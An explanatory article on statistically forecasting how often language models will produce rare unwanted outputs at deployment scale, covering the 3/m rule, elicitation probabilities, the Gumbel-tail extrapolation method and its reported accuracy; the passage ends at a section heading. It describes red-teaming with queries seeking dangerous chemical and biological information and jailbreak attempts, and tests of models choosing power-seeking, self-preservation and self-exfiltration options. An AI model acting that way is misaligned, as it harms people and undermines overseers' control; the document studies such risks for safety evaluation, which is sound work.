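# Forecasting rare language model behaviors at deployment scale from limited test samples

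## Why does a clean test say so little about millions of uses?

Forecasting rare language model behaviors means using a limited test before release to predict how often a model will produce output its developer does not want once the public is using it. That output might be instructions for making a weapon, a report of work the model never did, or a harmful action in a task that involves software tools. A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from probabilities that depend on the text so far. In evaluations before release, developers send the model a set of queries (also called prompts), collect its outputs, and use a judge, often a second language model, to decide which outputs show the unwanted behavior.

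These tests contain far fewer queries than a model receives once deployed. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts thousands of test examples with billions of queries a day. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day, or 29,000 a second. At that rate, ChatGPT matched the volume of a 1,000-query test about every thirtieth of a second. The service has since grown to 1.2 billion active users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). The evaluation size, m, is the number of queries tested, and the deployment size, n, is the number the forecast covers.

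### What zero failures rule out

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 queries and the judge finds no failures. If the trials are independent and all fail at the same unknown rate p, a clean run of m trials has probability (1 − p)^m. With m = 1,000, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 produces a clean run 90% of the time. A rate of 1 in 1,000 still does so 37% of the time, and a rate of 3 in 1,000 does so 5% of the time. The usual 95% confidence limit sits at that 5% mark, because any higher rate would make a clean run rarer than one in twenty. Solving for the limit gives

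(1 − p)^m = 0.05, so m × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/m

since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

A test of 1,000 queries with no failures is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, which would produce 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 3 million queries without a failure. Lowering it to one in a billion takes 3 billion, more than ChatGPT received in a day in mid-2025.

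Medicine has used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) restated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were claiming zero mortality in a series of operations. Drug-safety staff apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can overstate their frequency. This is because 3/m is the highest rate that is plausible given the data, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero.

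Treating the upper limit as a cautious estimate can lead to bad choices. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen for caution may backfire in later calculations. Suppose one model passes 1,000 trials without a failure, so its limit is 0.3%, and another fails 100 times in 100,000 trials, so its rate is 0.1% and its limit is about 0.12%. A developer who compares limits will pick the second model, though the first may be much safer.

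A best guess also requires a prior, a statement of which rates seemed likely before the test. Even priors that statisticians designed to be neutral give different estimates. Under a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, zero failures in 1,000 give an average estimate of about 1 in 1,000. Under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, the estimate is about 1 in 2,000. Depending on the convention, the same clean test therefore gives 1,000 expected failures in a million uses, 500 expected failures, or a ceiling of 3,000. The paper on priors recommends including whatever is already known, which for a language model might be its predecessor's record.

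Even a known rate leaves the outcome to chance. At exactly one failure per million, a million independent uses produce one failure on average, but the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

The other 37% of such deployments have no failures, and about 26% have two or more. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example but puts the chance of at least one failure at roughly 1, because it approximates 1 − (1 − p)^n as np. This approximation is good when np is far below 1, but it overstates the chance here. A 1,000-query test would catch this behavior about one time in a thousand.

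### Which query arrives, and which output comes back

A single failure rate combines two sources of chance, the query a user sends and the output the model samples. The same query can lead to a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. An evaluation that collects one output per query gives very little information about this variation in outputs.

Angell and colleagues measured how much such tests miss. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, without any jailbreak (wording meant to get around a refusal). For each request, they first took the model's greedy output, which always uses the most probable next piece of text, and then drew 10,000 random outputs. The share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Some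 of this rise may come from errors by the judge that labeled outputs as harmful. A rate of one false alarm per 10,000 outputs would wrongly flag about 63% of requests that never produce a harmful output. Olmo's low figure suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on its outputs.

The remedy is to give each query a number in place of a verdict. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a query x as the chance that one sampled output shows the behavior:

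p(x) = Pr[B(o) = 1], with o an output sampled from the model in response to x

where B(o) is 1 if the output shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. Some papers call this quantity query risk. To estimate it, a tester can sample k outputs and take the fraction that show the behavior, though with k = 100 a query at 1 in 10,000 will usually look the same as a query at zero. When the behavior is one exact piece of text, the tester can calculate the number directly from the model's own probabilities, without sampling.

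Two models can fail a pass-or-fail test equally often even though their elicitation probabilities differ on every query. Suppose model A gives a bad output once in 1,000 tries on every query, while model B gives a bad output every time on one query in 1,000 and never on the rest. Both have an average elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, so in a test with one output per query, each trial is equally likely to fail for either model, and no amount of such testing can tell them apart. Sampling 10,000 outputs for each of a few queries would distinguish them, because model A would fail about ten times on each query and model B would most likely never fail. The difference matters in deployment because anyone who finds or copies one of model B's bad queries will get a bad output every time.

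Elicitation probabilities also reveal near misses. All 1,000 queries in a test might pass, even though their probabilities of eliciting the behavior range from one in a billion to one in fifty. The largest probabilities, and how fast they grow as more queries are tested, provide evidence about untested queries.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues turn elicitation probabilities into three quantities. Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n queries:

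max of p(x₁), p(x₂), …, p(xₙ)

It stands for the most effective single prompt that anyone will send. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ:

Pr[p(x) > τ]

With a high threshold, it counts the queries that produce the behavior routinely and leaves out those that do so by a fluke. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one instance when the model answers each of the n queries once:

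1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

In an invented set of ten queries, five have elicitation probabilities of 0.7, 0.05, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.001, and the other five have probabilities of zero. The worst-query risk is 0.7. With τ = 0.5, only one query exceeds the threshold, so the behavior frequency is 10%. Lowering τ to 0.02 raises it to 20%. The chance that all ten answers are harmless is 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.28, so the aggregate risk is about 72%. Two larger invented sets show how much the measures can differ.

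| Invented set of queries | Worst-query risk | Behavior frequency (τ = 0.5) | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten queries above | 0.7 | 10% | 72% |
| 10,000 queries, one at 0.9 and the rest at zero | 0.9 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 10,000 queries, all at 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0% | 99.3% |

When every query has a 0.0005 probability of producing a bad answer, no single query is dangerous, but the 10,000 answers will contain five bad ones on average. A test of 100 of these queries, with one output each, produces no bad answers 95% of the time. Blocking the worst query would barely reduce the risk, whereas in the set with a single query at 0.9 it would remove all of it. Jones and colleagues found this spread-out pattern in their experiments on requests for dangerous information, where aggregate risk could be high even when no individual query had a high elicitation probability.

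Worst-query risk and aggregate risk grow with the number of queries, n, while behavior frequency is a property of the query population and does not depend on n. Jones and colleagues estimate all three using a threshold Q(n), which a randomly chosen query reaches with probability 1/n. For 100 queries this is the 99th percentile of elicitation probabilities, and for 10,000 queries the 99.99th. They use Q(n) as their forecast of the worst-query risk among n queries. At least one of n random queries reaches Q(n) about 63% of the time, so the forecast is a middle estimate by design. Q(n) also gives the behavior frequency: if Q(n′) equals τ, the frequency is 1/n′. For aggregate risk, they simulate deployments by drawing elicitation probabilities from the curve of Q(n). A small test cannot reach the upper end of this curve, so their Gumbel-tail method estimates it by fitting a straight line to the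 ten highest transformed elicitation probabilities.

### What the forecasts take for granted

Most forecasts of this kind assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and study only the change in the number of queries. They acknowledge that attackers may adjust their queries to the model and that users may put a more capable model to new uses. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI make forecasts by replaying past ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model. They likewise caution that the predicted rates hold for the traffic they sampled, and that traffic changes with seasons, world events and new tools.

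The forecasts also assume independence, meaning that the result of one use carries no information about the result of the next. Independence is what allows the multiplication in the formulas. Angell and colleagues, for instance, write the chance that the worst of n queries exceeds τ as

1 − (Pr[p(x) ≤ τ])^n.

If one query in 10,000 exceeds τ, the probability that at least one of 20,000 independent queries does is 1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%. Real queries are not independent, because people retry prompts and share the ones that worked. Test queries can also be related, and a thousand written from ten templates may provide little more information than ten.

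### Rates the sample shows and rates it does not

Williams and colleagues mostly estimate rates directly from counts rather than extrapolating to them. If a behavior turns up 100 times in a million conversations, its estimated rate is 1 in 10,000, with a random error of about 10%, because a count of K events typically varies by about √K. This method requires no theory about the shape of the tail, but it needs a large sample. Estimating a one-in-a-million rate with the same precision takes 100 million conversations.

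Their paper also calculates how rare a new kind of misbehavior can be before an audit is liable to miss it. They had about 700,000 sampled items, required at least ten sightings, and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten unknown kinds. The resulting floor is 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. A behavior at that rate would appear 20 times in the sample on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The 3/m rule would put the floor for the same sample at about 1 in 233,000, so requiring ten sightings and covering ten kinds raises the floor nearly sevenfold. Even the higher floor holds only if the audit never overlooks a behavior that appears ten or more times in the sample.

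Failures can be much rarer than that and still matter. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing one. For such cases, they suggest skewing the sample toward conversations where misbehavior is more likely and then correcting for the skew.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate instead. In one example, 100 jailbreak attempts have all failed, and a developer wants to know whether any of 100,000 more from the same source will succeed. Counting successes helps little, because zero in 100 is compatible with a success rate of 3%, or 3,000 of the 100,000. The developer can get a more precise answer from the elicitation probabilities of the 100 failed attempts and an assumption about how the highest values keep rising as the number of queries grows.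 That assumption can be checked only within the range of the data. Jones and colleagues checked theirs only on deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, because finding the true answer for millions or billions of queries would have cost too much.

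## How does the Gumbel-tail method extend a small test to a large deployment?

The straight line in the Gumbel-tail method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues extend the line from the ten riskiest queries in a test to queries too rare to appear in the test. They compare this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold the water is further down.

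The calculation uses the survival function, S(t), which gives the share of queries whose value exceeds t. It also uses the inverse, the quantile, which is the value that a given share of queries exceeds. If 10 of 1,000 queries have elicitation probabilities above 0.0001, then S(0.0001) is 1%, and the quantile for a share of 1% is about 0.0001. The threshold Q(n) is the quantile for a share of 1/n, and it can be estimated directly from a test of 1,000 queries only up to about n = 1,000.

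### Fitting the line

The method starts from an elicitation probability p for each test query, the probability that the query produces the behavior. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated p directly for one exact text or a keyword within it. For behaviors that can take many forms, they estimated p by sampling 100 outputs per query. The fit needs ten queries with estimates above zero, so they raised the number of outputs to 500 if fewer than ten queries produced the behavior. The importance sampling of Angell and colleagues can produce such estimates from far fewer outputs.

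Each probability then becomes an elicitation score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

with natural logarithms. A query at p = 0.0001 has −log p = 9.21 and a score of −2.22, while a query at p = 0.5 has −log p = 0.69 and a score of 0.37. Higher scores mean riskier queries. The two logarithms spread the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so any score on the extended line converts back into a valid probability. A straight line through log p alone has no such protection. If p rises from 0.0001 at 100 queries to 0.001 at 1,000, a line of that kind reaches 1 at a million queries and an impossible 10 at ten million.

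Next, the tester ranks the scores and assigns each one a survival probability. The i-th highest of m scores gets i/(m + 1), so in a test of 1,000 queries the top score gets 1/1,001 and the tenth gets 10/1,001. Jones and colleagues do not state this rule. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, an analysis of the method's errors, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) inferred it from the points that Jones and colleagues plotted.

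Ordinary least-squares regression then fits a line to the ten highest scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Setting S equal to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast quantile:

−log n = aQ + b, so Q = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print this last formula as −(log n − b)/a, which appears to have the wrong sign on b. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct form.

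Undoing the two logarithms turns the score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q)). Written in terms of n, the forecast is

−log p = C × n^(1/a), with C = e^(b/a)

This is a power law and a is negative, so each tenfold increase in n shrinks −log p by the same proportion, and p rises toward 1.

### From 1,000 queries to a million

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the top 1% start at p = 0.0001 and the top 0.1% at p = 0.001. Two points determine a line, so this example doesn't need a regression. −log p is 9.21 at n = 100 and 6.91 at n = 1,000, so it falls by a quarter when n grows tenfold. Continuing the pattern gives 5.18 at 10,000 queries, 3.89 at 100,000 and 2.91 at a million, which correspond to probabilities of 0.006, 0.02 and 0.05. The developer would forecast that the worst of a million queries elicits the behavior about one time in twenty, roughly 50 times the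 probability at the top of the test.

In this example, a is about −8.0 and b is about −22.4. With the sign as printed, the formula would put the worst-query risk at 0.99 for 100,000 queries and 0.97 for 1,000 queries, but the developer measured 0.001 for 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues presumably used the correct sign in their calculations, since their average absolute errors on similarly small probabilities were below 0.02.

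Small changes in the measurements have large effects on the forecast. The table holds the top 1% value at 0.0001 and varies only the top 0.1% value.

| Measured start of the top 0.1% | Forecast for 100,000 queries | Forecast for 1 million | Forecast for 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 0.0015 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.56 |

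Raising the measurement from 0.001 to 0.0015 nearly doubles the forecasts for 100,000 and a million queries. Raising it from 0.0005 to 0.002 increases them tenfold.

The same line also gives the other two risk measures. In the original example, it reaches the threshold τ = 0.1 at about 6.6 million queries, so the forecast behavior frequency is one in 6.6 million.

To estimate aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues use the extended line for simulated queries in the top 1/m and the test results for the rest. In the example, a deployment of 100,000 queries would have about 100 in that top group. Their average probability of producing the behavior is about 0.003, so the chance that at least one of them does is about 26%, before counting the other 99,900 queries. The worst-query risk for the same deployment is 0.02.

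In the example, the line passes 0.5 at about 100 billion queries and keeps rising toward 1. A developer who trusts it at every scale is therefore assuming that some prompt elicits the behavior almost every time, and that enough queries will eventually include that prompt. If the model's elicitation probabilities could never exceed 0.03, they might follow the line for a while and then level off. A test whose highest values are near 0.001 would not reveal this limit.

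### What extreme value theory proves

The theory's central result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. It concerns the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. Repeating the n draws many times gives many such maxima, which have a distribution of their own. These maxima usually increase as n grows, so statisticians shift and rescale them to keep them comparable. If the distribution of the rescaled maxima then approaches a fixed shape other than a single point, that shape must belong to one of three families, called Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull.

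The upper tail of the individual values determines both the family and whether a straight-line Gumbel-tail forecast will be right. The table does not account for random error.

| How the individual scores behave | Family of their maxima | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential tail: every equal step up in score divides the share above it by the same factor | Gumbel | Correct |
| Normal (bell curve): each step up divides the share by a larger factor than the last | Gumbel | Too high |
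| Pareto (power-law tail): each step up divides the share by a smaller factor than the last | Fréchet | Too low |
| Uniform: no score can exceed a fixed limit | Weibull | Too high |

Jones and colleagues derive their line from the Gumbel distribution itself. A Gumbel variable with location μ and scale β stays at or below x with probability e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β). Its survival function is therefore 1 − e^(−ε). Far up the tail ε is tiny, and 1 − e^(−ε) is nearly equal to ε, which gives

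log S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β

This is a straight line with slope a = −1/β and intercept b = μ/β. The paper argues that the individual scores have the same kind of tail whenever their maxima tend toward a Gumbel distribution, because the maximum of a large sample is the largest of its parts' maxima.

This last step needs an extra condition, as the normal distribution shows. Maxima of normal draws tend toward a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of the normal survival function is curved. One normal draw in 100 exceeds 2.33 standard deviations, and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. A line through those two points puts the one-in-a-million level at 5.38, which draws exceed only about once in 27 million. The true level is 4.75. A Gumbel limit ensures that the log survival function is nearly straight over a short stretch far enough into the tail. A forecast over three powers of ten requires it to stay straight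 over that whole range, which Schwarzer and Niekum list as a separate assumption of the method.

The theorem also does not specify which family elicitation scores belong to, or how large a sample must be before its top values behave like a tail. The ten highest scores are the top 1% of a 1,000-query test but the top 10% of a 100-query test, the smallest size that Jones and colleagues used. Queries in the top 10% may resemble ordinary queries more than the one in 100,000 that the developer is worried about. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and suggest improving the method by checking how well each of the three families fits the data before making a forecast.

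### The analogy with training

The reason for expecting Gumbel behavior comes from scaling laws, the regular patterns by which language models improve as developers train them with more computing power or more text. Developers measure this improvement with the log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text it should have predicted. The loss falls along a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales as computing power or text increases.

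Jones and colleagues reason that searching through queries is also a form of optimization. Someone who draws n queries and keeps the best one is looking for the highest probability of a target text, and therefore for the lowest −log p. If extra queries act like extra training steps, then

−log(−log of the highest p among n queries) ≈ A × log n + B

for some constants A and B, and the highest score rises in a straight line with log n.

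Both situations have the same quantity on the vertical axis, and the analogy offers a reason, which the theorem does not, to expect the line to stay straight over several powers of ten. But the resemblance is loose. Training changes the model at every step and builds on earlier steps, whereas the queries here are drawn independently and put to a fixed model, so later queries gain nothing from earlier ones. Training laws also describe an average over a large body of text, which is much steadier than a single maximum. The analogy also doesn't rule out a limit on how far wording alone can push a particular model.

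Jones and colleagues offer the argument as intuition, so the main evidence for the line is empirical. When they estimated elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling, many curves became roughly straight at the high end, but some did not. They attribute part of the irregularity to random variation in which queries they drew and to noise in the probability estimates.

### A bell curve instead of a line

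For comparison, Jones and colleagues also made forecasts with a simpler method, the log-normal baseline. It treats the elicitation scores as normally distributed, which is equivalent to treating −log p as log-normal (meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve). The tester fits a normal curve using the mean and standard deviation of all m scores. The expected maximum of n draws from this curve gives the forecast of worst-query risk. For aggregate risk, the tester draws whole simulated deployments from the same curve.

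In a test of 1,000 queries, the Gumbel-tail method fits its line to only ten of the scores, while the baseline uses all 1,000, so typical queries largely determine its result. If one bell curve described every query, the baseline would be the better choice, because 1,000 scores determine a curve much more precisely than ten. But the baseline becomes inaccurate when the riskiest queries don't follow the same pattern as the rest. For example, a bell curve describes most adults' heights well, but the very tallest people are taller than it predicts. The baseline also needs a usable score for every query. Jones and colleagues could not run it on their repeated-sampling data because too many queries had never produced the behavior.

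The bell curve also thins out faster at the top. If it passes through the two measurements in the worked example, with 1% of queries above 0.0001 and 0.1% above 0.001, it gives a worst-query risk of 0.012 for 100,000 queries and 0.025 for a million. These are about half of what the straight line gives. The gap is much wider for behavior frequency. The line predicts that one query in 6.6 million will exceed an elicitation probability of 0.1, while the bell curve predicts one in a billion. In practice, the tester fits the baseline's curve to the whole sample, so it need not pass through those two points.

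The gap is so wide because both curves are nearly flat this far out, so a small difference in height greatly shifts where they cross a threshold. Jones and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where the baseline moderately underestimated the highest quantiles and, as a result, extremely underestimated how often behaviors occur.

### How much depends on ten queries

Because the regression uses only ten points, each one can change the forecast substantially. Suppose the ten highest scores in the worked example lie exactly on the line. If the top query's elicitation probability were 0.002 instead of 0.001 and the other 999 queries stayed the same, refitting the line would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 0.02 to 0.05, and the forecast for a million from 0.05 to 0.13.

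Differences of this size arise by chance whenever a developer draws a new test set. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but in 95% of tests its true rarity is between 1 in 270 and 1 in 40,000. Jones and colleagues accept that this makes their forecasts sensitive to the particular evaluation set.

The forecasts also tend to be too high. The ranking rule i/(m + 1) gives the correct average for the survival probability, but the regression uses the logarithm of that probability, and on that scale the top queries are on average rarer than the rule assumes. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the fitted forecast therefore tends to rise too steeply as n grows, even when the true tail is straight. In their simulations of a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the forecast score was too high by an average of about 2.1 times the amount the true score rises when n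 grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). In the worked example, an error of that size would turn a true value of 0.02 into a forecast of 0.05. Jones and colleagues had noticed in one experiment that their forecasts were slightly too high, and that the error grew as they extrapolated further.

Other ranking rules can remove this average bias, but not the random scatter. Fitting the line to more than ten scores usually reduces the scatter, but it includes less extreme queries, which tilt the line if the tail is curved. Schwarzer and Niekum used the top 50 of 250 scores in one experiment because using fewer scores gave large errors even when the tail was exactly straight.

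Estimating elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling introduces further error. Suppose that all 1,000 queries have a true probability of 0.01 and the tester samples 100 outputs from each. About 18 queries will show the behavior four times or more by chance. The ten highest estimates will then all be at least 0.04, and the tester will fit a line to sampling noise. Calculating each elicitation probability exactly from the model's output probabilities avoids this, as does resampling the top queries before fitting the line.

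None of these corrections helps if the test lacks the kind of query that causes the worst failures. A kind that makes up one query in 10,000 will be absent from 90% of 1,000-query tests, but a deployment of 100,000 queries will contain about ten examples. When the test misses that kind, its ten highest scores describe only more common kinds, and the forecast can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum count a representative test set as the method's other main assumption, and they also found underestimates on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

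## How accurate have forecasts of the most dangerous queries been?

Most evidence on the Gumbel-tail method's accuracy comes from Jones and colleagues, who tested it on Anthropic's models from 2024. In their main experiment, 72% of forecasts of the worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. The rest were off by a factor of thousands on average.

For the misuse experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 topics, ten about dangerous chemicals and nine about biological agents. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned to comply with any request wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out a piece of dangerous information. The researchers removed queries that already contained the key word of the answer, then measured elicitation probabilities on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base model behind each (the version before its training as an assistant).

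To score the forecasts, the researchers divided each topic's queries into as many non-overlapping pairs of sets as possible, each with a small evaluation set and a large deployment set. They compared the forecast from each evaluation set with the highest elicitation probability in the paired deployment set. Evaluation sets ranged from 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets from 10,000 to 90,000. The behavior tested was producing one exact sentence containing dangerous information.

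### Worst-query risk

The main measure of accuracy is the absolute log error, the distance between the forecast and the true value in powers of ten. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 (a factor of about 50) for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. If a forecast of one in a million is wrong by a factor of 50, the true value is either one in 20,000 or one in 50 million.

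The very small absolute errors that Jones and colleagues report for this test mean little, because when the true probability is 0.001, even a forecast of zero has an absolute error of only 0.001.

The two methods also tended to err in opposite directions. The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low 34% of the time and the log-normal forecast 72% of the time, whereas an unbiased forecast would be too low about half the time. The log-normal method's underestimates were larger. Underestimates are usually the worse mistake in a safety decision because they can lead a developer to release a model that needed more work.

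The table gives average absolute log errors for a selection of settings.

| Method and evaluation size | n = 10,000 | n = 30,000 | n = 50,000 | n = 70,000 | n = 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-tail, m = 100 | 2.15 | 2.14 | 2.20 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Gumbel-tail, m = 200 | 1.80 | 1.86 | 1.82 | 1.66 | 1.16 |
| Gumbel-tail, m = 500 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 1.71 | 1.80 | 1.43 |
| Gumbel-tail, m = 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.22 | 1.37 | 1.46 | 1.21 |
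| Log-normal, m = 100 | 2.10 | 2.35 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 2.77 |
| Log-normal, m = 1,000 | 2.03 | 2.28 | 2.26 | 2.43 | 2.51 |

Larger evaluation sets improved the Gumbel-tail method's forecasts much more than the baseline's. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the method's average error from 2.02 to 1.34 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 105 to about 22), while the baseline's error fell by only 0.08. Jones and colleagues suggest this is because the ten highest scores in a larger set are more likely to lie in the true tail. With only 100 test queries and the shortest extrapolation, the baseline was slightly more accurate.

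According to the paper, both methods get worse as n grows. The log-normal rows mostly fit this, but the Gumbel-tail errors at n = 90,000 are the lowest or second lowest in each row. One possible reason is that if the key-word filter removed more than a tenth of a topic's queries, the topic could not supply a deployment set of 90,000, so the last column may cover fewer topics. The columns from n = 50,000 upward also rest on few forecasts, because 100,000 queries yield only one evaluation and deployment pair per topic and model, or at most 76 forecasts per cell.

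### The 86% headline

In Anthropic's summary of the work, Jones and colleagues state that when they extrapolated from about 900 queries to 90,000 in this experiment, 86% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true risk, which sounds much better than a factor of 50.

The 86% and 72% figures differ partly because they cover different settings. The 72% covers all the combinations of evaluation and deployment size. The 86% is for a single combination, with an evaluation set near the top of the tested range and the deployment size at which errors were lowest.

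The rest comes from averaging, because a minority of very large errors can raise the average. The closest setting in the table, an evaluation set of 1,000 queries and a deployment of 90,000, has an average error of 1.21, a factor of 16. If 86% of those forecasts had errors no larger than 1, the other 14% must have averaged at least 2.5, a factor of about 300. If the 86% had a more plausible average error of 0.4, the other 14% would have averaged about 6, a factor of a million. Across all settings, 72% of errors are at or below 1 and the overall average is 1.67, so the remaining errors must average at least 3.4, a factor of 2,500.

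The typical forecast was better than the average suggests, and the failures were much worse. A developer who makes one forecast can't tell whether it is typical or a failure, because the method produces a single number without an error range. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements they would like to see.

### Behavior frequency and aggregate risk

The Gumbel-tail method was most clearly better at forecasting behavior frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. Exact sentences rarely have high probabilities, so Jones and colleagues instead used the probability of a single key word in the sentence. They drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each topic and used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. They made forecasts only when fewer than one query in m exceeded the threshold, because that is when a developer would most need a forecast.

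With 100 test queries, the Gumbel-tail method's forecasts were off by a factor of 7 on average (an average log error of 0.84). With 1,000, they were off by a factor of 6 (0.76). The log-normal baseline's average error rose from a factor of 2,000 (3.31) to 11,000 (4.04). If one query in 20,000 truly exceeds the threshold, a typical Gumbel-tail forecast would be between one in 3,000 and one in 130,000. The log-normal baseline usually underestimates, and its typical forecast would be about one in 90 million.

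Averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets on a logarithmic scale halved the Gumbel-tail error to 0.38 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2.4, but barely changed the baseline's error. This suggests that about half of the Gumbel-tail error came from chance in which test queries were sampled, while nearly all of the baseline's error came from assuming the wrong curve. A developer with one evaluation set has no other forecasts to average, so the error before averaging is the relevant one.

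Aggregate risk is the chance that the behavior occurs at least once across the whole deployment. Gumbel-tail forecasts of this risk from 1,000 queries had an average log error of 1.3 (a factor of about 20), compared with 2.5 (a factor of about 330) for the baseline. The Gumbel-tail error grew slowly with deployment size, from 1.14 at 10,000 queries to 1.36 at 500,000.

The 500,000-query result is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the researchers had only 100,000 queries per topic and built larger deployments by repeatedly sampling from them. Each query appeared about five times on average, and any kind of query too rare to be in the original 100,000 was missing entirely. The researchers note that this slightly understates the true aggregate risk in the larger deployments.

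### Sampling complete answers

In a smaller experiment that measured something closer to actual misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the topic's key word anywhere. They excluded topics where they had found an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more in a trial of 100 queries. Evaluation sets again ranged from 100 to 1,000 queries, but the largest deployments had only 10,000.

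Forecasts of worst-query risk had an average absolute log error of 0.17, a factor of 1.5, according to the paper's main text, though its appendix gives 0.12. The researchers could not run the log-normal baseline on these data, so they compared their forecasts with the simplest alternative, which was to assume that the worst query in deployment will be no worse than the worst in the test. That assumption had a log error of 0.47, a factor of 3.

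The probabilities here were much higher and the extrapolations shorter than in the forecasts with an error of 1.7, so an error of 0.17 does not make this forecast ten times as good. High probabilities leave less room for error. If the true value is 0.5, a forecast can be too high by at most a factor of two.

The most useful result is that the forecast exceeded 0.5 in 75% of the cases where some deployment query had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but no test query did. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test would have missed all of these cases. But Jones and colleagues do not report how often the forecast exceeded 0.5 when no deployment query did, and it is hard for a developer to act on a warning without knowing the rate of false alarms.

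Forecasts of behavior frequency had an average log error of 0.76, about the same as with the key-word probabilities.

### Questions about misaligned actions

Jones and colleagues also tested whether ordinary uses of a model might bring out misaligned choices. Developers adapt a model to a task with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for various occupations and personalities. It also wrote 107 two-option questions: 41 on power-seeking, 33 on self-preservation (avoiding being shut down) and 33 on self-exfiltration (copying its own weights or important information elsewhere). It then answered the questions. The elicitation probability was the model's probability of choosing the misaligned option, and Jones and colleagues forecast it for the system prompt that raised it the most.

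| Test | Gumbel-tail: absolute error | Gumbel-tail: log error | Log-normal: absolute error | Log-normal: log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All single questions | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Single questions with no test value above 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Combined scores over ten questions | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

In Anthropic's summary, Jones and colleagues highlight the top row, where the forecast's absolute error is about 2.5 times lower than the baseline's. That row includes questions on which at least one system prompt had already produced a misaligned choice during the test, so a developer would have known about the problem without a forecast. On the remaining questions, the errors are closer, at 0.14 for the forecast and 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers combined each system prompt's probabilities over ten questions, the two methods performed about equally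 well.

The two methods again differed widely in how accurately they forecast behavior frequency, the share of system prompts that make the misaligned option the more likely choice. The average log error was 1.05 for the Gumbel-tail method, a factor of about 11, and 4.10 for the baseline, a factor of about 13,000.

### Choosing a model to write test queries

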